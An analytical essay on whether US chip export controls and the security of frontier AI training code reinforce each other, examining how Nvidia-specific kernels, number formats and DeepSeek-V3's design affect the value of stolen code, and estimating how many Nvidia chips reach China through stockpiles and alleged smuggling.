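# Nvidia-specific training code, chip export controls and the protection of AI codebases

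## The claim that chip controls and code security support each other

Training code is the software that turns data and computing power into a trained AI model. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep most of their training code secret. Much of the world's training code runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which of those chips Chinese companies may buy. A Chinese developer who wants to match the leading American models therefore faces both the export controls on chips and the security that protects the American companies' code.

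The claim is that chip export controls and code security each make the other more effective. If code written for Nvidia chips is of little use on other chips, a thief who has few Nvidia chips gains little by stealing it. A smuggled chip is also less useful to a buyer who lacks good code to run on it. The claim matters in practice because no laboratory can guard everything equally well, so someone must decide which code gets the strongest protection.

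### What a training codebase contains

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of words until the predictions are good. A later stage, reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights again by rewarding answers that succeed at some task. Training code carries out both stages by feeding in the data, dividing the arithmetic among thousands of chips, applying the adjustments, and resuming the run when a chip fails.

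Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model at once, whereas code and the know-how behind it are the means of making further models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, draws this contrast and concludes that some know-how is strategically worth more than any single model, because a developer can apply it to successive generations of models.

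The know-how has layers. The top layer is the recipe, which consists of the model's architecture, the mixture of data, the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the methods of reinforcement learning. A recipe isn't specific to any chip. Parts of it may fit in a few sentences, but its effect can be very large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because methods improved. Researchers express such gains as effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and code that use it.

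The lowest level of the code consists of kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. Kernels depend heavily on the details of the chip. For example, language models use an operation called attention to relate each word of a text to the others. A simple attention kernel writes a huge table of scores to the chip's main memory and then reads it back, which leaves the arithmetic units waiting much of the time. FlashAttention, a kernel published in 2022, works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. An engineer can learn that idea in an afternoon and use it on many kinds of accelerator. But the best block size and the timing of each load depend on the particular chip, and a version written for an Nvidia chip will not run on an Ascend, the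 accelerator made by the Chinese company Huawei, until somebody rewrites it.

Engineers write so many of their kernels for Nvidia chips partly because Nvidia gave them the tools early. It released CUDA, its programming platform, in 2007, years before the present AI boom, and researchers built the common AI software on it. Specialists who want closer control of the chip use PTX, a lower-level instruction language beneath CUDA. A laboratory that buys Nvidia chips can draw on nearly two decades of libraries, debugging tools and trained programmers.

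The chips themselves have also been better than the Chinese alternatives. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a strong supporter of export controls, said Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei. He expected the gap to take ten or twenty years to close because the "tech stack is so deep". This is one competitor's estimate from early 2025, and it concerns hardware more than code.

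### What the export controls restrict

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before shipping certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips. In October 2022 it brought Nvidia's A100 and H100 under control. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, versions for China in which the links between chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. A year later BIS restricted these too, by setting limits on a chip's total processing performance (its operations per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it handles) and on its performance density. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces this sequence, along with parallel controls on advanced memory and on the machines that make advanced chips, which make it harder for Chinese companies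 to produce their own substitutes. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models, the most capable of their time. The restrictions have never been a complete ban, and BIS has both loosened and tightened them. In January 2026 it made Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case licenses, and in November it extended the controls to chips in foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

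### The argument in steps

The case for mutual support rests on three premises.

1. Frontier training code is tuned to Nvidia chips.
2. Code tuned to Nvidia chips loses much of its worth on other chips.
3. Export controls limit the number of Nvidia chips that a rival can use.

Two conclusions follow.

- **Conclusion A.** Chip controls lower the value of stolen code to that rival.
- **Conclusion B.** Code security lowers the value of the chips that leak through the controls.

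Each premise is an empirical claim that evidence could overturn. The first would fail if an inventory of a laboratory's code showed that most of the value was in the recipe and that the kernels were a small, replaceable part. It is also false as worded for any laboratory that trains on hardware other than Nvidia's, such as Google, which trains its Gemini models on its own accelerators, called TPUs. This exception weakens the argument little, because a thief without TPUs would also find it hard to use code tuned to them.

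The second premise depends on how much work it takes to port code, which means rewriting or translating it so that it runs well on another accelerator. Huawei supplies its own programming platform, CANN, for the Ascend. Suppose a team of engineers, perhaps with AI systems doing most of the rewriting, could move a stolen codebase to CANN in a few weeks and lose only a little speed. Premise 2 would then be false, and chip controls would reduce the value of stolen code only by leaving the thief with less computing power overall. The premise could also fail because a thief who cannot run a kernel can still read it and learn which of many possible designs a better-funded laboratory found worth keeping.

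The third premise would fail if a count showed that a rival already has, or can rent, enough Nvidia chips for frontier training. The controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who ends up using a chip, spot shipments diverted through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent power in the cloud. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves currently provide none of these abilities. The Congressional Research Service also identifies stockpiling as a gap, and points to terms that China's competition authorities set in 2020, which require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

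Suppose a rival has 100 units of computing power, 40 from Nvidia chips and 60 from Chinese ones, and steals kernels that raise the output of the Nvidia chips by half but do nothing for the others. The theft adds 20 units. If export controls had limited the rival to 20 units of Nvidia chips, the same theft would have added only 10, so the controls make stolen code less useful (Conclusion A). Now suppose a smuggler brings the rival Nvidia chips worth 10 units. The rival gets 15 units from them with the stolen kernels but only 10 without, so protecting the code makes smuggled chips less useful (Conclusion B).

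Each protection limits the damage when the other fails, but it doesn't follow that tighter chip controls make code security a better investment. In the example they make it a worse one, because good security denies 20 units to the well-supplied rival and only 10 to the rival under chip controls. Each protection does make the other a better investment where the rival has to reach some fixed level. If a frontier training run needed 85 units, chip controls alone would leave the rival with 90 and code security alone would leave it with 100, but both together would leave it with 80, too few for the run.

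The result changes if the thief takes a recipe. If the recipe doubles the output of every chip, whoever made it, a rival that controls had cut from 100 units of computing power to 80 now has the equivalent of 160. Controls still reduce the gain somewhat, because the rival has less computing power to double. But the recipe works on Chinese chips too, so the rival can use them to make up the shortfall. Theft of this kind counteracts the chip controls, and hardware lock-in (the loss of performance when code runs on chips it was not written for) does not limit the effect.

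### Published statements that come close

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest to Conclusion A in the published work. They write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it, but add that a thief without those resources might sell it to someone better equipped or use it to close one particular gap. A sale matters for chip controls because the relevant stock of chips may then be the buyer's. Their point also applies to computing power in general rather than to Nvidia chips specifically, although they do include ease of transfer between types of hardware among the things that make an insight attractive to steal.

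The same study also contains the opposite idea, that a country with stolen algorithms could offset its disadvantage in hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models performed competitively with leading American ones on several tests after training that reportedly took about a tenth of the computing power. The example is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, as a footnote in the study acknowledges, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware well above $500 million. DeepSeek's efficiency is also not evidence about theft, since a company can develop such methods through its own research.

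In 2025, Amodei made an argument similar to Conclusion B. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, but at every point a developer with more chips still got a better model. He inferred that better methods make chip controls more important, because each billion dollars' worth of chips now buys a more capable system. If good methods make chips more valuable, then denying a rival those methods makes its chips less valuable, but Amodei did not draw that conclusion. He listed export controls and help against industrial espionage as separate requests to the US government, without saying how one affects the other.

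His concern about espionage was the theft of something much smaller than a codebase. He said that many of the secrets worth protecting are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". No data supports the dollar figure, and his company would benefit from the help he was asking for, but the remark still indicates what the head of a leading laboratory fears losing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further the year before. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and he called protecting them much more important than export controls. He guessed that the controls made computing power about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. Methods were improving by about a factor of three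 each year, so leaking one year's secrets would cancel the controls' effect. He expected several years' worth of such secrets to accumulate before human-level AI arrived. These figures are forecasts by an author urging the government to act, and they assume that a thief can make full use of the secrets.

Aschenbrenner also thought that a researcher could pass on many of these secrets in a short conversation. He and Amodei agree that such secrets can be brief, which weakens the claim. An idea that takes a few lines to write down or a few minutes to explain is usually part of the recipe, and a competent team can write new code for it on whatever chips it owns. Both men give strong reasons to protect know-how but little reason to think that chip controls would make stolen know-how useless, because hardware lock-in protects the secrets they had in mind least.

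Other work discusses both chips and secrets without saying how they interact. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts chips, which are physical objects that a government can track and control directly, with algorithms and data, which are intangible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions which algorithmic secrets a project should guard most tightly, and what forecasts of AI progress imply for export controls and for the security of secrets. None of these sources makes the full argument that Nvidia-specific code leads chip controls and code security to support each other. The three premises and two conclusions above combine RAND's point that know-how depends on computing power with Amodei's point that better methods make chips more valuable. They also add the link through code that works well only on Nvidia hardware, which needs support from the evidence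 on kernels and porting.

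## Sorting training code by how much it depends on Nvidia hardware

The first premise, that frontier training code is tuned to Nvidia chips, is too coarse to apply to a whole codebase. One file may contain settings that would work on any chip, and the next may contain instructions for a single Nvidia chip model. Each part needs to be judged separately, by what would happen if a thief moved it to different hardware. It might fail to run, run slowly, or run at full speed but give slightly wrong numbers. The last outcome can hurt a thief most, because a team may use up weeks of computing time before anyone notices.

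### The layers of a codebase

| Layer | What links it to Nvidia | On another maker's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Almost nothing, apart from a few settings chosen to suit the network | Works |
| Model definition in PyTorch or JAX | Calls to custom Nvidia kernels | Runs, except where it calls those kernels |
| Parallelism plan | Memory per chip and speed of the links | Runs slowly, or runs out of memory |
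| Communication library | Nvidia's own library and network hardware | Fails until engineers replace it |
| Number formats | The formats and rounding of Nvidia's arithmetic units | Fails, slows down or gives subtly wrong results |
| Kernels | Memory sizes, instructions and timing | Fails until engineers rewrite it |
| PTX | The instruction language itself | Fails |

The training recipe doesn't specify a chip, and most of its settings work unchanged on other chips. For example, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, has the same effect on any chip whose arithmetic is accurate enough.

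Engineers write the model itself in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which provides common operations under standard names. The code for a matrix multiplication, for example, doesn't specify a chip, and the framework selects a suitable kernel for the available hardware. But if engineers have replaced a standard operation with their own Nvidia kernel for speed, the program stops at that line on another chip, and someone has to supply a substitute.

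A frontier model is too large for one chip, so a parallelism plan divides the work among many. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In tensor parallelism, several chips share every large multiplication and must exchange partial results constantly. The best mixture depends on the links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long one exchange of data would take while the model answers users. It would take 121 microseconds over 400-gigabit network cards and less than 7 over the links in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that joins 72 chips. Both figures are theoretical best cases. They differ by a factor of 18, so a plan designed for one kind of link would leave chips idle or links unused on the other.

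The communication library carries out the exchanges. Nvidia's is called NCCL, and Huawei has a counterpart for the Ascend, so replacing the standard calls is fairly routine. Communication code that a laboratory has written itself is much harder to replace.

Number formats are the most likely source of subtle errors. Storing each number in fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but rounding coarser. Training long relied on 16-bit formats such as BF16, but newer Nvidia chips also support 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic. Small formats cover a narrow range of values, so software gives each group of numbers a shared scaling factor to make them fit. Which groupings are efficient depends on the chip.

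*FLAMIA* (2026), a design for training attention on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, shows how much such a constraint affects the software. Blackwell's instructions require each group of numbers that shares a factor to lie along the direction in which a multiplication adds up its terms. Attention training uses six tables of numbers, and each takes part in two multiplications that add in different directions. The usual method therefore needs two compressed copies of every table, and making them can take a substantial part of the time. *FLAMIA* shares one factor across 32 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), which works in both directions. But that factor depends on the later tokens as well as the earlier ones, and a model learning to predict the next token must not receive any information about what follows. Careless code could leak this information without producing an error message.

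Anthropic encountered hardware-specific errors of this kind in 2025 while serving its models to users. According to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's account, a misconfiguration on its TPU servers corrupted some outputs, and a hidden bug in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, affected requests to one model for almost two weeks. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' reports confusing. During training there are no users to report a similar fault, and the only sign may be a model that learns slightly less than it should.

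Kernels and PTX depend most on Nvidia hardware. An engineer can make a kernel more portable by writing it in Triton, a Python-like language whose compiler supports several makers' chips, but the kernel may run more slowly. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) measured their attention kernel at up to 2.7 times the speed of a Triton version on Nvidia's B200. That gap fairly indicates how much speed a thief could lose by using portable code for this one operation.

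### DeepSeek-V3 as a documented case

American laboratories publish little about their training code, so the best-documented example comes from a Chinese company working under the export controls. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a large language model on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had reduced the speed of the links between these chips to 400 gigabytes per second, from the H100's 900, a deeper cut than it made for the A800. DeepSeek designed much of its system to cope with those slow links.

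The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. A router sends each token to eight of the 256, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are used for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. Because the saving comes from doing less arithmetic, a thief could get it on any chip. The optimizer settings, the learning-rate schedule and the decision to include more mathematics and programming in the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data don't depend on the chip either. The technical report lists many of these settings in about a page.

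The experts sit on different chips, however, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek found that, without special measures, the chips would spend about as long communicating as computing. Its engineers used several techniques to address this, which differ a good deal in how well they would work on non-Nvidia hardware.

**Limited routing.** Chips in the same eight-chip server exchanged data at about 160 gigabytes per second, while servers exchanged it at 50. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once for each server, then reaches its experts over the faster links inside, whereas eight experts in eight servers would require eight crossings. The technique suits any cluster with fast local links and slow distant ones, but the limit of four was suited to this cluster. Because that limit is part of the model's architecture,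 even a recipe can depend partly on the hardware.

**Overlapped scheduling.** Training alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. In a pipeline, some chips wait while others finish. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds data in from both ends and has chips compute on one batch while another is in transit. A standard schedule with P stages leaves chips idle for (P − 1)(F + B), where F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass through one stage. DualPipe leaves them idle for (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W), where F&B is the time for both passes run together and W is the time for the part of the backward pass that deals with the weights. With DeepSeek's 16 stages, the first factor falls from 15 to 7.

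Neither formula refers to Nvidia, and other researchers have already reworked the schedule. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's weights, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the two-directional part is unnecessary and can be removed with a simple procedure. A thief would still have to retune the overlap between computing and communication for different chips, because DeepSeek's engineers balanced the two by hand.

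**Processing units reserved for communication.** An H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek used 20 of them, or 15%, to move data between the two networks instead of doing arithmetic. Its engineers wrote custom PTX instructions so that this traffic would interfere less with the memory caches that the other units need. This code is Nvidia-specific in the strictest sense because it cannot run on an Ascend, and it would have no purpose on a chip with separate circuits for communication. DeepSeek regarded the arrangement as wasteful and asked chip makers to build such circuits.

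**Block-scaled 8-bit training.** DeepSeek did most of its heavy arithmetic in FP8, which in theory doubles the speed of BF16. It used a separate scaling factor for every 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and for every block of 128 by 128 weights. Its engineers found that the H800's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, kept only about 14 bits when adding up long series of FP8 products. In a preliminary test with 4,096 terms, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. To reduce the error, the engineers moved the partial sum to more accurate units after every 128 terms. In trials with this method on two smaller models, the loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of its value under BF16.

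The idea of fine-grained scaling carries over to other chips, and Nvidia built support for a similar scheme into Blackwell. The remedy for the 14-bit sums is specific to one generation of chips. It would waste time on a chip that adds more accurately, and might be insufficient on one that adds less accurately, in which case the run would continue with larger errors than the developer expected. On a chip without FP8 arithmetic, a team would have to return to 16-bit formats and give up the theoretical doubling of speed.

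DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism in training, because the H800's slow links made it inefficient. A developer with H100s, whose links are more than twice as fast, might reasonably use it. The hardware shaped the design so clearly that *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the design as evidence that DeepSeek was telling the truth about its chips. The analyst Ben Thompson had pointed out that many of the techniques are ideal for chips with limited bandwidth between them.

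There is some direct evidence that the ideas reach Huawei hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek grouped its H800s and overlapped computing with communication, and calls these strategies valuable references for running the same models on Huawei's system. The paper covers serving finished models, which is easier than training them. The transfer also involved no theft, since DeepSeek had published the methods and later released much of the code.

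A codebase can also contain ideas that its owner could not use. Zhao and colleagues describe a logarithmic number format that gave better training accuracy than FP8 with the same number of bits. DeepSeek dropped it because converting to and from the format could have added 50 to 100% to communication overhead on its chips. A rival whose chips convert numbers more efficiently might get more from that experiment than DeepSeek did.

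### Lock-in between Nvidia generations

"Nvidia chips" is too broad a category for sorting training code. Nvidia's recent generations of AI chips are Ampere, which includes the A100, then Hopper (H100, H800 and H200) and Blackwell (B200 and B300). Successive versions of FlashAttention, the attention kernel that works in small blocks, show how much speed depends on matching code to the chip generation.

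FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's theoretical arithmetic speed, while good matrix-multiplication kernels reached 80 to 90%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi et al., 2024) attributes part of the shortfall to instructions suited to the older Ampere chips. The larger problem was that FlashAttention-2 worked in a fixed order, whereas Hopper chips such as the H100 can fetch data, multiply matrices and do other arithmetic at the same time. In FlashAttention-3, some groups of threads only fetch data while others only compute. Two computing groups also alternate, so that one multiplies matrices while the other calculates exponentials, a slower step that attention requires. In one test, this alternation raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With all its improvements, FlashAttention-3 reached 75% of the chip's theoretical speed.

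Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that their algorithm would work on any GPU that handles simultaneous operations and low-precision arithmetic well enough. Their kernel, however, relies on instructions that exist only on Hopper.

Blackwell required another redesign because each of its processing units multiplies twice as fast as a Hopper unit but calculates exponentials at the same rate. For one typical block of work, attention needs two matrix multiplications, with 4 × 128³ operations in total, and 128² exponentials. Each unit on a B200 performs 8,192 multiplication operations and calculates 16 exponentials per clock cycle, so the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. On Hopper the multiplications take 2,048 cycles, so a kernel has plenty of time to finish the exponentials in the meantime, but the B200 leaves no spare time.

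Zadouri and colleagues dealt with this by approximating some of the exponentials with polynomials, which ordinary arithmetic units can calculate. They also rebuilt the kernel around an on-chip memory that Hopper lacks. Their kernel, FlashAttention-4, reached 71% utilization on the B200. They write that moving a Hopper kernel to Blackwell unchanged either wastes a lot of performance or is impossible, because Hopper's matrix instructions do not work on Blackwell. Even this solution may not stay useful for long, since the B300 computes exponentials twice as fast, which partly relieves the bottleneck.

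Whether old Nvidia code runs on new chips depends on which hardware features it uses. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026), ordinary PTX runs on every later generation, but PTX that uses Hopper's special features does not run on Blackwell. Nvidia explains on its developer site that most of these features concern the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in training. Tuning a kernel more closely to one generation therefore makes it faster on those chips but less likely to run on the next generation. FlashAttention-2 still runs on the H100, but at less than half of the chip's theoretical speed, while FlashAttention-3 cannot use Blackwell's tensor cores without a rewrite.

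Chips differ even within a generation. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention kernels written for consumer Blackwell graphics cards cannot make full use of data-center Blackwell chips, because the two kinds of chip deliver data to their tensor cores differently.

Stolen code is harder to use on older chips than on newer ones, because Nvidia only promises that old code will run on newer chips. Someone who steals Blackwell code and owns Hopper chips can still use the recipe, the model definition and any ordinary kernels, which can be recompiled from source. Kernels that use Blackwell's special instructions won't run on Hopper, and FP4 training is no use there because Hopper has no FP4 arithmetic. Ampere chips have neither FP4 nor FP8 arithmetic. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, likewise finds that FlashAttention's advantage is greatest on Hopper and Blackwell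 and modest on older hardware.

This protection is incomplete because repositories usually keep their history. A thief who steals Blackwell kernels may also get the earlier Hopper versions, which would run on the H200s that BIS may now license for China.

The FlashAttention figures measure only one operation. If attention takes 30% of the time in a training run and a better kernel makes attention twice as fast, the run takes 85% as long as before, a speedup of about 18%. That is worth having on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is far less than the jump from 35% to 75% suggests. All these versions of FlashAttention are open source, so a thief gains only from private kernels that are better than the public ones.

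### Laboratories that use other chips

Google's kernels are the known exception to the first premise, since they run on TPUs. Stealing them would not make smuggled Nvidia chips more useful, so Conclusion B does not apply to this part of Google's code. The kernels would also be harder to use without their supporting software. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Google has kept private its TPU compiler and the code that coordinates very large groups of TPUs. Google's higher-level code is more exposed, because programs in JAX can run on both TPUs and Nvidia chips.

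Anthropic fits the premise less well. In an announcement about new computing capacity, Anthropic (2026) said it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, with Amazon as its main training partner. This mix is growing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports TPU and GPU contracts worth $800 billion. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve TPUs, and OpenAI plans to buy them too. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes a custom chip that Anthropic is co-designing to run finished models, part of a strategy that Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google already follow.

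Given these contracts, we can't safely assume that a leading American laboratory's code is mostly specific to Nvidia hardware. But the contracts cover serving as well as training, and we can't tell from them how much of the code for either depends on one kind of chip.

Engineers who use several kinds of chip still have to optimize code for each one. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that each platform "has different characteristics and requires specific optimizations". But using several kinds of chip also changes how engineers organize the code, in ways that would help a thief.

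If a laboratory uses only Nvidia chips, its engineers can let hardware details spread through the whole codebase. A model definition may call a particular kernel directly, and a parallelism plan may hard-code the size of a server. A thief with other chips would have to find and replace all of these details. A laboratory with three kinds of chip has strong reasons to collect them in one place, behind a common interface that specifies each operation's inputs and outputs. To add the Ascend as a fourth kind, a thief would write new kernels to fit that interface and could leave most of the other code unchanged.

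Such a laboratory also needs tests that compare results across platforms, because the chips round numbers differently and its engineers must know which differences are harmless. These tests may be more useful to a thief than any of the kernels, because they would catch subtle errors that are otherwise hard to find during training. Comparing three versions of the same kernel, each written for a different chip design, also shows which choices follow from the operation and which from the chip.

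The move away from Nvidia that protects American laboratories from high prices may also make their code easier for a Chinese rival to adapt. This advantage to the rival is partly offset because some of the stolen kernels will be for TPUs or Trainium, and the rival is unlikely to have many of either. The argument is based on how software usually works, as no laboratory has published an inventory of its code that could be used to test it.

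### A sorting procedure

A laboratory can sort its own code in four steps.

1. Divide the repository into parts that each do one job, and search them for anything that exists only on Nvidia hardware. Signs include PTX, tensor-core instructions, calls to NCCL and fixed numbers such as 132 processing units.
2. Run each part on the kinds of chip that the likely thief owns, including older Nvidia generations. Record whether it runs, how fast, and whether its results match those of a slower, high-precision version. A laboratory without Ascends can use another maker's chip as a rough substitute.
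3. Ask whether an engineer could explain the part's main idea on a single page. If so, count that page as portable, even if the code is not.
4. Compare the part with the best public alternative, since nobody needs to steal what is free.

Each part then falls into one of four groups: portable as it stands, portable only as an idea, usable on Nvidia chips generally, or usable on only one Nvidia generation. DeepSeek-V3's learning-rate schedule is portable as it stands, and DualPipe is portable only as an idea. Standard NCCL calls work on Nvidia chips generally, while the repair for 14-bit sums is useful only on Hopper.

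Programming language is an unreliable guide to how much code depends on Nvidia hardware. FlashAttention-4 is written entirely in a language embedded in Python, which many people associate with portable research code, yet it is among the most hardware-specific kernels in public use. Ordinary PTX looks far more specialized, but it will run on every later Nvidia generation. A C++ program that cleans training data may not depend on the accelerator at all.

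File size is no better a guide. The file with a model's settings may be the shortest in the repository, and it is often the most useful to someone with different chips. Security staff who focus on the large, difficult-looking kernel files could leave the settings file open to every employee.

The tests in step 2 can also mislead. A part that runs on an Ascend and produces plausible output may still be wrong by a percent or two, so running is not enough to show that it is portable. A part that fails may still become portable if a translation tool or an AI system can rewrite it, and the test results will go out of date as those tools improve. The laboratory should also repeat the sorting whenever it changes chips. Moving from Hopper to Blackwell can leave it with kernels that a rival's H200s can no longer run, while adding a fourth kind of chip may make the whole codebase easier for a rival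 to move to other hardware.

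## Counting the Nvidia chips a rival can use

The third premise is that export controls limit the number of Nvidia chips a rival can use. Nobody publishes that number, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, court cases and customs data, with a good deal of guesswork. A Chinese developer can keep chips it bought before a ban, buy smuggled ones, buy them under a US license or through a subsidiary abroad, or rent them from another company.

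These routes overlap. A smuggler may sell servers to a Chinese company that rents them to a laboratory, and a count of rented chips may include a subsidiary's chips in Malaysia. Counting the chips inside China first and then those abroad reduces the risk of counting the same chips twice.

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip by every route. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including Chinese-made chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the world total. A companion article estimated how much computing power China's models need and reached nearly the same figure. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within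 a factor of ten.

H100-equivalents are a poor guide to what a thief can do with stolen code, because they ignore the differences between Nvidia's chip generations.

### Chips bought before each ban

The count of legal purchases is the firmest of the estimates, because the sellers are public companies and report their revenue.

| Chip | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
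| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Total | 1,930,000 | 441,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and China's share has to be inferred. ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that have worn out, and the oldest A100s date from 2020.

Half of the computing power in this stock comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2023 export rules. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so it runs finished models well but is poor at training new ones. Excluding the H20s leaves about 217,000 H100-equivalents suited to training, nearly half of that from Ampere chips.

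### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most careful public estimate of smuggling, gives a median total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly what the American laboratory xAI had at that time.

The researchers estimated the smuggling trade in two ways. On the export side, they listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted or missing. They lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who import directly. The median estimate was 530,000 from the first method and 700,000 from the second.

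The weakest input is the detection rate. The researchers' central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but their range is 10 to 80%, and they based the guess partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The dealer calculation is no more precise, since its range for a typical dealer's sales is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000, well within Epoch's range, but the two estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed much of its dealer calculation from the same study. A mistake about dealers in that study would affect all three.

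A single case can also change the totals substantially. Half of the computing power on Epoch's list is from one prosecution, of people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. When that case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but in the indictment they identify only $510 million worth as reaching China.

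EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes this and four other American prosecutions, with a total of 14 defendants. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal, posed as the buyer. In Houston, they allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that doesn't exist. The Super Micro indictment alleges that inspectors were shown dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, and that a broker and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. A separate indictment in Taiwan alleges that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China.

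If these allegations are right, a physical inspection is weaker evidence than it seems. This matters in the disputed case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. An Nvidia audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of them but could not find the other 50,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch's list gives reduced weight to the missing 50,000, so its estimate should fall somewhat if Nvidia is right. But Grunewald also cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, based on two people who know her. Some of those may be the same chips.

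Counts based only on documents are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. The value of the shipments is about half a percent of that alleged in the Super Micro case. The group covered only six months of procurement records and counted only chips named in the paperwork, so its figures show that the routes exist but give almost no idea of their size.

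The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips designed for China, such as the H20. It comes from a proprietary model of where every AI chip goes, which outsiders cannot check.

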